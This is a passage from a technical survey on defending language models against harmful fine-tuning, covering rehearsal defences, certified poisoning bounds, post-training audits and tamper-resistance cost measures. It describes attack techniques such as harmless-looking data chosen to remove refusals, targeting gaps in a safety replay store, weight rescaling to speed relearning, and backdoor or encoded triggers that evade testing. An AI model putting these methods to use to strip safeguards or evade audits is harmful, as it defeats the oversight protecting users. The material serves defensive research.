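*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* examines the old task, safety training, instead of the new one. It trains several versions of Llama-2 on safety data that is more or less similar to the later fine-tuning data, measured by the cosine between a model's internal representations of the examples. Refusals weakened more when the two datasets were more similar. After safety training on 5,000 examples and later training on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 44.7 per cent of test requests if the safety data was similar, 41.3 per cent if it was random and 39.7 per cent if it was dissimilar.

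The effect is modest. The largest gap the paper highlights, 10.3 points, comes from the 13-billion-parameter model after training on dialogue summaries. But the two groups of models already differed by about 6 points on average before that training, so fine-tuning may account for less than half of the gap. With openly harmful data, the 7-billion-parameter model showed no consistent gap, and in one comparison the order reversed. The amount of safety data mattered more. On Alpaca, the rate of harmful answers was 56.3 per cent with 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples and 32.3 per cent with all 7,774.

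This is compatible with the linear-theory finding that repeating a task does no lasting harm, because two data sets can have similar representations and still train a model to respond differently.

The paper recommends that developers keep their safety data private, since an attacker who had it could write fine-tuning data to resemble it, though none of the experiments tested this attack. The advice still matters for rehearsal, because Alssum and colleagues and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado both took their rehearsal data from WildJailbreak, which is public. A provider with several safety-trained models can also use the similarity result by giving each customer the model whose safety data least resembles the customer's fine-tuning data.

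The experiments with harmless data chosen to do damage are more worrying. The paper groups Alpaca's questions by similarity and draws 100 from a cluster of requests for lists. Training on these raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 0 to 56.3 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for 100 openly harmful examples. Adding safety examples equal to 10 per cent of the data, as SafeInstr does, gave the following results on the model with the full safety set.

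| Fine-tuning data | Without safety examples | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 list questions, harmless | 69.7 | 60.7 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 64.0 | 44.3 |

On dialogue summaries, where safety examples made up 3 per cent of a much larger set, the same defence cut harmful answers from 29.7 to 2.7 per cent. Rehearsal thus helped least against harmless-looking data chosen for its effect. The defence against that data used only ten safety examples, 10 per cent of 100, and a larger store, weighted as in dark experience replay, might have done much better. But no screening for harmful content would have stopped the list questions.

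### What an adaptive test would need

None of the five studies' main experiments used training data chosen to defeat the defence under test. The list questions come closest, but they were selected without considering the safety examples used alongside them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado call for stronger attacks in future work, but they mean cleverer test prompts, such as optimised suffixes, and not different training data.

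In an adaptive test, the attacker would know the method and, in the worst case, the contents of the store. The attacker could then draw every harmful example from the areas the store covers least, and the tester would report the attack success rate in those areas as well as the average. The attacker would look for harmful requests whose gradients are nearly orthogonal to those of the stored refusals when attacking A-GEM, and for harmful requests that the classifier scores as safe when attacking the adaptive constraint.

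The test should cover poison ratios up to 100 per cent. Alssum and colleagues stopped at 30 per cent, which is reasonable for a customer who also wants a good mathematics model, but someone who only wants to remove the refusals has no reason to include any mathematics data. The test also needs disguised harmful data, such as the list questions, the "obedience" examples of 2023 or encoded text that moderation filters cannot decode. Alssum and colleagues cite an attack that uses encoded text but did not run it.

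The relevant figure is a defence's worst result over a stated number of attacker attempts, the same for every defence. The provider would fix its settings before the attacks, at a set rate of refusals on harmless prompts. Otherwise a stronger penalty or a larger replay store could improve the score while making the service worse for honest customers.

Much of this could reuse the experiment of Alssum and colleagues, which already has a public source for the store, a public source of harmful examples, and measures of both kinds of refusal. A first adaptive test of dark experience replay could sort the harmful examples by their distance from the store and raise the ratio beyond 30 per cent. The same run could include EWC, which none of these studies has tested on a language model with poisoned data.

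## Guarantees that hold for any poisoned data

An adaptive test covers only the attacks the testers try, so a defence that passes can still fail against a customer who tries a different one. A proof could cover every data set. Data-poisoning researchers have long worked on such proofs, and they call the resulting bounds certificates. Their setting resembles provider-run fine-tuning, but most certificates assume the attacker controls a limited number of examples, whereas a hostile customer may have written all of them.

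### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy is a property of training methods that use random noise, originally meant to hide whether any one person's record was in the data. Training is ε-differentially private if changing one example in any data set changes the probability that the trained model falls in any given set of models by a factor of at most e^ε. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) showed in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that this property also limits poisoning.

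Their proof turns the clean data into the poisoned data one example at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so after k changes

P(unsafe output | poisoned data) ≤ e^(kε) · P(unsafe output | clean data)

Privacy researchers call this step from one example to k examples "group privacy". The theorem assumes nothing about the content of the bad examples. It holds even if the attacker knows all the training data and the method, but not the values of the random noise.

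At ε = 0.1, ten bad examples can multiply the chance of an unsafe output by at most 2.7. For a hundred, the bound is about 22,000, which is too large to be a useful limit. In the refusal example, where the model answers 0.7 per cent of the time, ten bad examples could raise that to at most 1.8 per cent, and fifty could raise it to as much as 99 per cent.

These figures are averages over the training noise. An average of 1.8 per cent could mean that every run produces a slightly weaker model, or that 1.8 per cent of runs produce a model that answers everything. In the second case, a customer who submitted the same job 100 times would have an 84 per cent chance of getting such a model at least once.

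The theorem compares the model with one trained the same way but without the bad examples, so it does not cover ordinary forgetting. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on harmless data, its attack success rate rose to 12.7 per cent. If private training also raised the rate to that level, ten bad examples could raise it further, to 34.5 per cent.

A provider could extend the guarantee to forgetting by counting every customer example as bad, since removing them all leaves the original model plus noise. With 5,000 examples, limiting any increase in probability to a factor of 2.7 then requires ε = 0.0002. But the same limit applies to what an honest customer wants to teach. A model that solved a type of problem 10 per cent of the time could solve it at most 27 per cent of the time after training on all 5,000 examples.

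Private training of neural networks usually satisfies a weaker definition, which adds a small constant δ to the probability bound. Ma and colleagues proved a version of their theorem for this definition. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, 93 bad examples make the bound useless even if the clean model never gives an unsafe answer. In their experiments on simpler learners, attacks succeeded once the attacker could change enough examples, but did less damage than the theory permits.

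Developers already fine-tune language models with differential privacy to stop the models from leaking their training data, as *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes. No published work appears to have tested differential privacy as a defence against harmful fine-tuning.

### Separate models that vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into partitions, trains a separate model on each and has the models vote on every answer. Adding or removing one example changes only one partition, and therefore at most one vote. If 400 of 500 models refuse a request and 100 answer it, the refusal withstands any 149 insertions or deletions. In general, the number of insertions or deletions an answer is guaranteed to withstand is about half the gap in votes between the two leading answers, so it can never exceed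 half the number of models.

The proof treats a model as compromised as soon as its partition changes, so it needs no assumption about how poisoned examples affect the model. But it requires that the same partition always produce the same model, which Levine and Feizi ensured by sorting the examples and fixing the random seed. The rule that assigns an example to a partition must also depend on that example alone, because otherwise inserting one example could move others to different partitions.

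The drawback is that each model is trained on little data. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which the vote is still provably correct for half the test images.

| Data set | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
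| Small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

To withstand a given poison ratio in fine-tuning, the provider needs more than twice as many models as there are bad examples. At a ratio of 10 per cent, the default of Alssum and colleagues, that leaves fewer than five examples per model, however large the data set. Above 50 per cent, no certificate is possible. The baseline is again the vote after clean training, so if harmless data has already weakened most of the models, the certificate may only guarantee that poisoned data won't change a bad answer.

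*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies partition voting to language models. Because changing one token affects all the later ones, the models vote on each token in turn. The paper also separates two guarantees. Stability means that poison cannot change the output. Validity, which is usually what matters for safety, means that poison cannot produce a particular harmful output.

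The largest experiment split 50,000 examples of tool use, in which a model calls other software, among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison about 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. The models' vote chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent without fine-tuning. On a single GPU running the models one after another, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but lowered the accuracy to 54 per cent and the median certificate to 163 examples.

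The certificates were much smaller when Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one. With nine bad examples, they could rule out a chosen harmful first token for only 26 to 55 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. A collective certificate, which assumes the attacker must use one poisoned data set against 100 prompts together, raised this to between 93 and 99 per cent. These higher figures don't apply to an attacker who cares about only one request. The printed formula for the collective certificate also lets the attacker influence only models that already vote for the harmful token, which seems backwards. If the experiments used that formula, the higher figures are too optimistic.

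Voting gave more protection than it could certify. When an attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the preference data to make the models promote a chosen subject, the attack's highest success rate was 48.9 per cent against a single model and 5.7 per cent against the corresponding vote.

### Worst-case loss after filtering

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a defender who deletes outliers and then trains on what remains. The trained model minimises the total loss, so its total is no higher than that of any other parameter setting. The loss is never negative, so the loss on the clean data cannot exceed that total. If the attacker adds a share ρ of bad examples, then for any setting one cares to choose,

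loss on clean data ≤ clean loss at that setting + ρ · (largest loss there of any example that passes the filter)

Choosing the setting that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the best bound. It limits the damage without any list of known attacks.

The bound assumes that the clean data is plentiful enough for training loss to predict test loss, and that the filter doesn't delete much that matters from it. The loss must also be convex, meaning that it has a single valley, so that training reliably finds the minimum. Neural networks violate this condition, and Steinhardt and colleagues note that an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. Calculating the bound requires the clean data, so they recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage.

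The results depended heavily on the data and on the filter. When the task was to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, a filter that used the true centre of each class guaranteed an error of at most 7 per cent with 30 per cent poison. For film reviews, which have far more features, 3 per cent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent with the same kind of filter. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift them, and the error on the digits reached 40 per cent. The gradient-length filter of Bach and colleagues has the same weakness.

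The earlier replay bound uses two of the same steps but does not need convexity, and a fixed filter would tighten it. Suppose the provider rejects every customer example on which the original model's loss is above 2. In the refusal example, this removes the openly harmful answers, whose loss is 5.0. Replay at β = 10 then keeps the average refusal probability on the stored prompts above 81 per cent whatever data passes the filter, compared with 60 per cent without the filter. However, high-loss examples are often the ones from which an honest customer's model has most to learn.

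*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) computes a region that contains every parameter setting an attacker could reach. It does this by carrying all the allowed changes to the data through the training calculations at once. Such regions tend to widen with each training step, which would be a serious problem for a model with billions of parameters.

### Proven trade-offs in language-model fine-tuning

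Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, proved bounds for two kinds of protected fine-tuning. The first is plain replay, where λ is the weight on the stored safety data. Its excess safety loss shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, apart from a remainder that depends on how well the stored data represents the original safety data.

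A second theorem shows that the customer's loss in capability is at most λ times a sum over the prompts that occur in both data sets, with each prompt weighted by how often it occurs in the safety data and how much the two sets' answers to it differ. If the data sets share no prompts, the customer loses no capability. A hostile customer needs the data sets to share prompts, and the penalty then suppresses the harmful capability.

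Neither theorem assumes an honest customer, but both assume that the model can represent any of the required answer distributions exactly and that training finds the exact optimum. The safety proof also needs a constant C such that no answer has a log probability below −C. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, C must be at least 1,037, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. The term 2C/λ in the proof is then below 1 only if λ exceeds about 2,070. A crude step in the proof makes this threshold so high. Using the actual loss on the customer's examples instead of C would give a bound close to the replay bound.

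The second kind of protection keeps the parameters within a fixed distance of the aligned model. The safety loss can then rise by at most that distance times its steepest slope within the region. This bound holds for any customer data, but nobody has a practical way to compute that slope for a large model, and sampling a few directions could miss the steepest one. The experiments used Orca, a collection of ordinary instructions, as the safety data, and the customer data was harmless, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not test refusals or an attack.

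*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) analyses reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics. It bounds how far safety can drift, and proves that safety does not degrade if the reward is statistically independent of it. The second result would not cover an attacker who writes the reward, because they would choose one that depends on safety.

### Testing the finished model

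A provider can also test the model after training, and reject it or return to the original if it fails. Such a test can give a statistical guarantee that needs no assumption about the training method, the poison ratio or the customer's honesty, and that also covers ordinary forgetting. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 330 randomly drawn harmful requests, the provider can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of unsafe answers to requests of that kind is below about 0.9 per cent.

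*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds such a test into training. It decides whether a candidate model passes by computing an upper confidence bound on the model's safety violations. One version uses Student's t-test, which is exact only if the average score follows a normal distribution. Another uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for bounded scores without that assumption but needs more data. With 330 requests, the Hoeffding bound is 6.7 percentage points above the measured rate, and reducing that margin to 1 point takes about 15,000 requests.

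Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. If an unacceptable model has a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test, a customer who submits 100 such models has a 99.4 per cent chance of getting at least one through, so the provider has to make the test stricter as attempts accumulate. The provider must also test the exact model it will deploy, because if safety scores vary between random seeds, one run's score is a poor predictor of the next run's. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency (2025)* compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints to test whether safety scores repeat across seeds, numbers of epochs and randomly sampled answers.

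Cloud companies already run tests like these, though not necessarily with statistical guarantees. Before a customer can deploy a model fine-tuned on Azure, Microsoft simulates conversations with it and checks whether the rate of harmful output is acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

A guarantee based on testing covers only the kind of request tested, so it misses backdoors and models that answer harmful requests only in a code. If a backdoor's trigger is four random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, it has about a billion billion possible values, so adding test prompts will not reveal it.

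Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) addressed this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* by giving a language model auditor access to the customer's data as well as to the models before and after fine-tuning. The auditor can infer from the data how the customer intends to prompt the model, then test it that way. They tried it on eight attacks whose individual examples all looked harmless, and on five benign fine-tuned models. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a standard set of harmful requests alone detected 19.4 per cent of the attacks, while the auditor with all its tools detected 56.2 per cent.

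That comparison uses very few benign cases. Each configuration had 100 audits of benign models, so a 1 per cent false-positive rate is a single false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, the full set of tools detected 6.2 per cent of the attacks, and the best smaller set detected 45.3 per cent. Some of the benign models had also become less safe by accident, which makes it harder to define a false alarm.

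Egler and colleagues left monitoring the model during use to future work. A provider that hosts the model has another chance to detect the attack during use, because the customer must eventually send the trigger or the coded request to benefit from it. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the provider seeing anything.

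## Defining resistance by what an attack costs

A developer who releases a model's weights has to build in any defence beforehand, so an attacker can study the defence before planning an attack. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, point out that the attacker also chooses how long to train. If a defence withstands 1,000 training steps, the attacker can run 2,000.

A promise of little forgetting on average is of no use against such a person. The developer needs a statement of the form "no attack that costs less than B succeeds", and a model's resistance is the largest B for which this is true. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, write it as a minimum:

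resistance(θ) = min over attacks A of τ(θ; A)

Here θ denotes the released parameters, and τ(θ; A) is the number of training steps attack A needs to reduce the loss on the harmful data to a chosen level, or infinity if it never reaches that level. The minimum is over a stated family of attacks.

Suppose three attacks on a model need 50, 400 and 3,000 steps to succeed. The model's resistance is 50 steps, the number the fastest attack needs, rather than the average of 1,150. Blocking that attack raises the resistance to 400, but making the slowest attack ten times slower doesn't change it.

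Experiments can therefore only lower an estimate of resistance. Showing that resistance is at least B requires a proof that covers every attack in the family.

### The immunization conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines an immunized model by four conditions. The main one is resistance, which the paper defines with a measure of harmfulness f and a threshold φ, the highest harmfulness the defender accepts. Strong resistance means that f stays at or below φ after any number of harmful training steps. Weak resistance means that f eventually passes φ, but only after more steps than the attacker can afford.

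The paper's formula for weak resistance, max_t f ≤ φ, requires harmfulness to stay within the limit at every step t, which is strong resistance again. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) states the defender's aim more clearly, which is to maximise the minimum number of steps that a successful attack needs. The maximisation comes first because the defender picks the model before the attacker picks the attack that breaks it in the fewest steps.

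| Condition | What it requires | Stability or plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Harmful training fails or takes very many steps | Low plasticity on harmful tasks, so that the protected behaviour stays stable |
| Stability | The defence leaves performance on harmless reference tasks about the same | Stability of general ability while the developer installs the defence |
| Generalization | A defence built with some harmful examples works against others | Neither; it sets the range of harmful tasks on which plasticity must be low |
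| Trainability | The model learns harmless tasks in about as many steps as an undefended one | Plasticity on harmless tasks |

"Stability" has a narrower meaning here than in continual learning. It covers only what the developer's defence does to the model before release, so general ability is the old task and the defence is the new one. Sun and colleagues also treated general ability as the old task when they protected it during safety training.

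Together, the conditions require a model that learns some things easily and others hardly at all. Because the attacker runs the training, this selectivity must be built into the weights. *Immunization* treats trainability as optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But it warns that honest users who want to adapt the model would then have a reason to break the defence.

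Generalization corresponds to the problem of gaps in a rehearsal store. The attacker won't use the developer's examples, so the paper recommends building the defence without one category of harm, such as animal abuse, and then attacking with that category. A harder test is to build the defence with toxic text and attack with answers to harmful questions.

### Steps, tokens and dollars

Researchers state attack budgets in several units, with no fixed conversion between them. Zloczower and colleagues trained on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 27,000 example passes, which took 3,375 steps with eight examples per batch. The same passes would take 422 steps with batches of 64 and 27,000 steps with batches of one, for about the same amount of computation.

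The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the largest settings reported in earlier studies. Łucki and colleagues ran up to 3,000 steps with one example per step, and Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 500 steps with as many as 128 examples per step. The first attack is six times larger in steps, but the second could be up to 21 times larger in example passes.

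O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and dangerous uses, from the data they used to pretrain a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They then attacked the model with 305 million tokens of such text over 10,000 steps, or about 30,000 tokens per step. The same number of steps on batches of 16 answers, each 100 tokens long, would use only 16 million tokens.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to compute the gradient. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 300 million tokens, that gives

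6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

Converting tokens to GPU time depends on how efficiently the software uses the hardware. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. Pretraining the model used 550 billion tokens and about 15,632 GPU-hours. The attack therefore used 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining, but 1/460 as much GPU time.

If a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent, the 10,000 steps cost about $100. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly notes that attacks on models that resist thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The 10,000-step attack took most of a day, but its price would deter few attackers.

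The dollar cost of an attack depends on how the attacker searches, which limits its use as a common unit. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures safeguards by the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable way of wording prompts that gets a model to answer harmful requests without any change to its weights. It estimates this cost for an attacker who screens each candidate on eight prompts before testing it fully, and for one who doesn't. Suppose one candidate in 100 works and the full test takes 200 prompts. Without screening, the attacker may need 20,000 prompts. With screening that rejects every bad candidate, about 1,000 are enough.

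### What skill does to the other figures

An attacker's skill is the hardest part of an attack budget to count, and it can reduce all the other parts. For example, a language model's attention layers multiply numbers called queries and keys. An attacker can multiply the query weights by 8 and divide the key weights by 8 without changing the model's answers, because the factors cancel. However, this does change how the model behaves in later training.

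The effect appears with two parameters, a and b, when only their product matters. The gradient of the product has squared length a² + b², which is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 64 at a = 8 and b = 1/8. A small training step with the same learning rate therefore moves the product about 32 times as far at the second point.

Rosati and colleagues tried rescaling in 2026 on a small language model that they had trained to lose a skill. In a single paired comparison, it cut the number of training steps needed to recover the skill from 280 to 25. Rescaling requires no data and only one pass over the weights. Their step counts exclude such preparation, and they note that a figure for total computation has to state it separately.

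They also rescaled the filtered biology model of O'Brien and colleagues and concluded that filtering may add little or no resistance. After 293 steps, the rescaled model answered 69.3 per cent of its training questions correctly, compared with 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model and 58.5 per cent for the filtered model without rescaling. The evidence does not fully support their conclusion, because the rescaled filtered model still scored 54.0 per cent on held-out questions, compared with 60.0 per cent for the unfiltered one. They also rescaled only the filtered model to speed up its training, although an attacker would speed up either.

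### What a budget has to come with

A statement such as "this model resists 1,000 steps" means little unless the tester also searched for a good learning rate. In 2024 tests, Rosati and colleagues evaluated Vaccine, a defence that trains refusals while disturbing the model's internal activations. They attacked Llama-2-7b-chat with 1,000 harmful examples and scored its answers with a harmfulness classifier. At a learning rate of 0.00003, the defended model scored 0.28 and the undefended one 0.47. At twice that rate, the scores were 0.70 and 0.73, so nearly all of the apparent protection was gone. *Immunization* advises testing learning rates from those too low for any learning to those high enough to ruin the model.

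The success threshold matters as much. *Immunization* discusses a strict threshold, which requires the attacked model to be no more harmful than the original safety-trained model was before any attack, and a lenient one, which requires only that it be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. The paper does not consider meeting the lenient threshold a real defence. In one of Zloczower and colleagues' experiments, six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B would all have met it, although they finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

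Harmfulness alone is also a poor measure of what the attacker has gained. In 2024, Rosati and colleagues tested an untrained model with random weights. After training on 10,000 harmful examples, it scored 0.86 for harmfulness, higher than the 0.74 of the real Llama model, apparently because it imitated the wording of the data. An attack should count as successful only if the model is still useful afterwards. Zloczower and colleagues check usefulness with 600 questions from four standard tests at 21 points during each attack. This check is especially important for defences designed to wreck the model when someone trains it on harmful data.

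Finally, the tester has to run the same attack on an undefended model. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended model is no evidence that the defence works. Such tests are still uncommon. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no results on tampering.

### Ratios to a reference model

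Attack cost can also be measured relative to an undefended or less defended model. The tester divides the cost of attacking the defended model by the cost of attacking this reference model, so hardware prices and batch sizes cancel if they are the same for both.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used such a ratio in *DETER* for models trained to be ignorant of medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, took a step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. They counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needs to bring the model to the loss of one trained on unfiltered data. For each model, the attack used the learning rate and schedule that required the fewest tokens. At 1 billion parameters, the attack took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as for a model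 trained only with data filtering.

An attack can require very little compute even when the ratio is 20. By the six-operations rule, 2.09 million tokens require about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would take roughly two minutes on one GPU at the speed of the biology attack.

The ratio also changes with the reference model. When the reference model was trained with individual medical tokens removed, instead of whole documents, the same attack needed only about 9 times as many tokens. The unfiltered model can't serve as the reference because it starts at the target loss, so the attacker needs no tokens.

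Ratios from different experiments may not measure the same thing. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) report a 7,000-fold slowdown in computation for their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters. This means the filtered model is as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model pretrained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The ratio measures the model's knowledge before any attack. When they fine-tuned models on medical text, they found filtering about ten times as robust as a leading method for making a trained model unlearn a subject.

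### Refusals and missing knowledge

Removing a model's refusals is a different task from teaching it knowledge it lacks. A model that refuses to explain something may still know the answer, in which case the attacker only has to change its reply. *Immunization* cites studies in which 15 harmful examples, or 100 harmless ones, were enough to remove GPT-4's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A model that never learned the subject has to learn it from the attacker's data. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models with two passes through roughly 150 million tokens of biology papers and report that the models still resisted substantially.

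Unlearning falls between the two, because the developer starts with a model that has already learned a subject and trains it to perform badly on that subject. If the knowledge is still in the weights, the attacker only has to recover it.

The distinction also limits how much of continual-learning theory applies. Refusing is an old task, so a model that stops refusing has forgotten something in the usual sense. Ignorance of a subject isn't an old task, and an attacker can teach the model biology without making it forget anything. Resistance then means only low plasticity on that subject, which continual learning normally treats as a defect.

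Filtering training data adds little resistance to harmful fine-tuning when the behaviour requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. After 1,218 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary one. It was also much easier to mislead with examples of harmful answers in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues caution that these models are small.

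An attacker may also get around missing knowledge without training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models did well on biology questions. Resistance is the minimum over a family of attacks, so if the family includes this one, resistance is zero training steps. They add that an attacker who can find the right passage could read it directly, so the model contributes less.

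Dangerous use often requires a model that both complies with harmful requests and has the relevant knowledge. In those cases, removing the refusals from a model that lacks the knowledge isn't enough, so a developer who combines refusals with missing knowledge makes the attacker spend effort on overcoming both.

### Training from scratch

An attacker who can pretrain a model doesn't need the released one, so the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch is the upper limit on resistance. For O'Brien and colleagues' model, that cost is about $47,000 (15,632 GPU-hours at $3 an hour), and no defence could make the same abilities more expensive to obtain. *Immunization* excludes such attackers from its definition and leaves them to policies that control access to computing power. Without that exclusion, strong resistance would be impossible, because an attacker with an unlimited budget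 could overwrite every weight and start again.

The ceiling on an attack's cost falls as computation gets cheaper, and it is lower still if someone has already released a comparable model without the protection. On a public test of the biology knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out, their most heavily filtered model answered 39.9 per cent of the questions correctly, their unfiltered model 52.8 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which anyone can download, 72.4 per cent. An attacker who wanted that knowledge would do better to start from Llama.

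## What can be proved about the cost of an attack

An attacker never needs more resources than it takes to train a model from scratch. A lower bound on the resources an attack needs is harder to prove, because it has to hold against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Most attempts start from optimization theory, which relates the number of training steps to the curvature of the loss and the distance to a solution.

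### Steps, curvature and distance

A loss is L-smooth if moving the parameters by a distance r changes the gradient by at most L·r. The constant L is at least as large as the greatest curvature of the loss, which is the largest singular value of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), meaning the largest factor by which the Hessian stretches any vector. Gradient descent is guaranteed to reduce the loss only if the learning rate is below 2/L. Above that, a step can overshoot the minimum and increase the loss, so greater curvature forces an attacker to use a smaller learning rate.

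Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, start from two textbook results. Let θ₀ be the released parameters, θ* a solution to the harmful task and ε the accuracy that the attacker wants. Gradient descent on any smooth loss finds a point where the gradient is no longer than ε after

k ≥ L²‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε²

steps. Nesterov's method, which adds momentum, brings a convex loss within ε of its minimum after

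k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

steps. With L = 100, a distance of 1 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give 100 million steps and 141 steps, although the two goals are not equivalent. Making L a hundred times larger multiplies the first figure by 10,000 and the second by about 10.

Both formulas are upper bounds on the number of steps an attacker needs, although Rosati and colleagues call them lower bounds. Their proofs show that this many steps are enough, so an attacker may need far fewer, and raising L may not protect a model as the formulas suggest. The first formula is also looser than it needs to be, because an earlier line of its proof gives a tighter bound of 2L/ε² times the amount by which the loss can still fall. A defence that doesn't change the model's outputs doesn't change that amount, so raising L a hundredfold multiplies the tighter bound by 100, compared with 10,000 for the first formula.

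Optimization theory has proven lower bounds, but they apply to the hardest loss in a class. For any number of steps k up to about half the number of parameters, there is a convex L-smooth loss on which no method that uses only gradients can bring the loss much closer to its minimum than L‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/k². So no such method can substantially improve on Nesterov's method for the class as a whole. A released model has one particular loss on the attacker's data, which may be much easier to minimize.

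For example, take the loss ½(10,000x² + y²), for which L is 10,000, and a learning rate of 1/L. An attacker who starts at x = 1, y = 0 reaches the minimum in one step. An attacker who starts at x = 0, y = 1 needs 23,025 steps to reduce the loss to a hundredth of its initial value. L and the distance to the minimum are the same in both cases, so no lower bound on the number of steps that depends only on those two quantities can exceed one.

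### A defence that raises the curvature

Rosati and colleagues also proved a real lower bound, but on curvature instead of steps. The Hessian of a network consists of blocks, one for each pair of layers. In a three-layer network, the block for the first and third layers contains the second layer's weight matrix as a factor. A matrix's largest singular value is at least that of any of its blocks, which gives

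greatest curvature ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

where σ₁(B) is the largest singular value of a weight matrix B. The matrices A and C depend on the data and the rest of the network, and σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of theirs. The angles measure how well the main directions of the three matrices line up. If either angle is 90 degrees, the bound is zero. Otherwise, a developer can raise the curvature as far as desired by enlarging σ₁(B).

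The SpecDef defence multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each of a few layers by a factor α. It then adds a layer next to each of these layers to cancel the change, so the model computes the same function as before. Even at α = 1 billion, scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most one point.

Whether this slows an attack depends on more than curvature. Suppose a model's output is the product of two parameters a and b, both equal to 1, and an attacker wants to bring it to 0 by minimising ½(ab)². The defender multiplies a by 1,000 and divides b by 1,000. The greatest curvature at the start rises from 3 to about a million, and a learning rate of 0.5, which worked before, now changes the output to about −500,000. But at a learning rate of 0.000001, a single step takes b from 0.001 to 0 and completes the attack. The nearest solution is now 0.001 away instead of 1. With the starting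 curvature as L, the value of the gradient-descent formula rises by a factor of about 110,000, yet the attack takes one step.

The defence can slow this attacker only through other parameters. If a parameter with a curvature of 1 also has to move, it would cover only a millionth of its distance per step at the new learning rate.

### What the experiments measured

Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B models with and without SpecDef, using three random seeds and several learning rates. In one attack they retrained a model on biology knowledge that its developers had suppressed, and in the other they fine-tuned a model on harmful answers. Each run ended when the model scored above 60 per cent on the attacker's task or collapsed, which counts as a success for the defence. A model collapsed when its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) had doubled.

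Some attacks used Sophia, AdaHessian or Muon, optimizers that adjust their steps to the shape of the loss and might therefore cancel the effect. The others used the standard optimizer, AdamW. The table gives the smallest tested multiplier at which every run collapsed at every learning rate.

| Attack | Learning rates | Multiplier α |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, relearning biology | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,500 |
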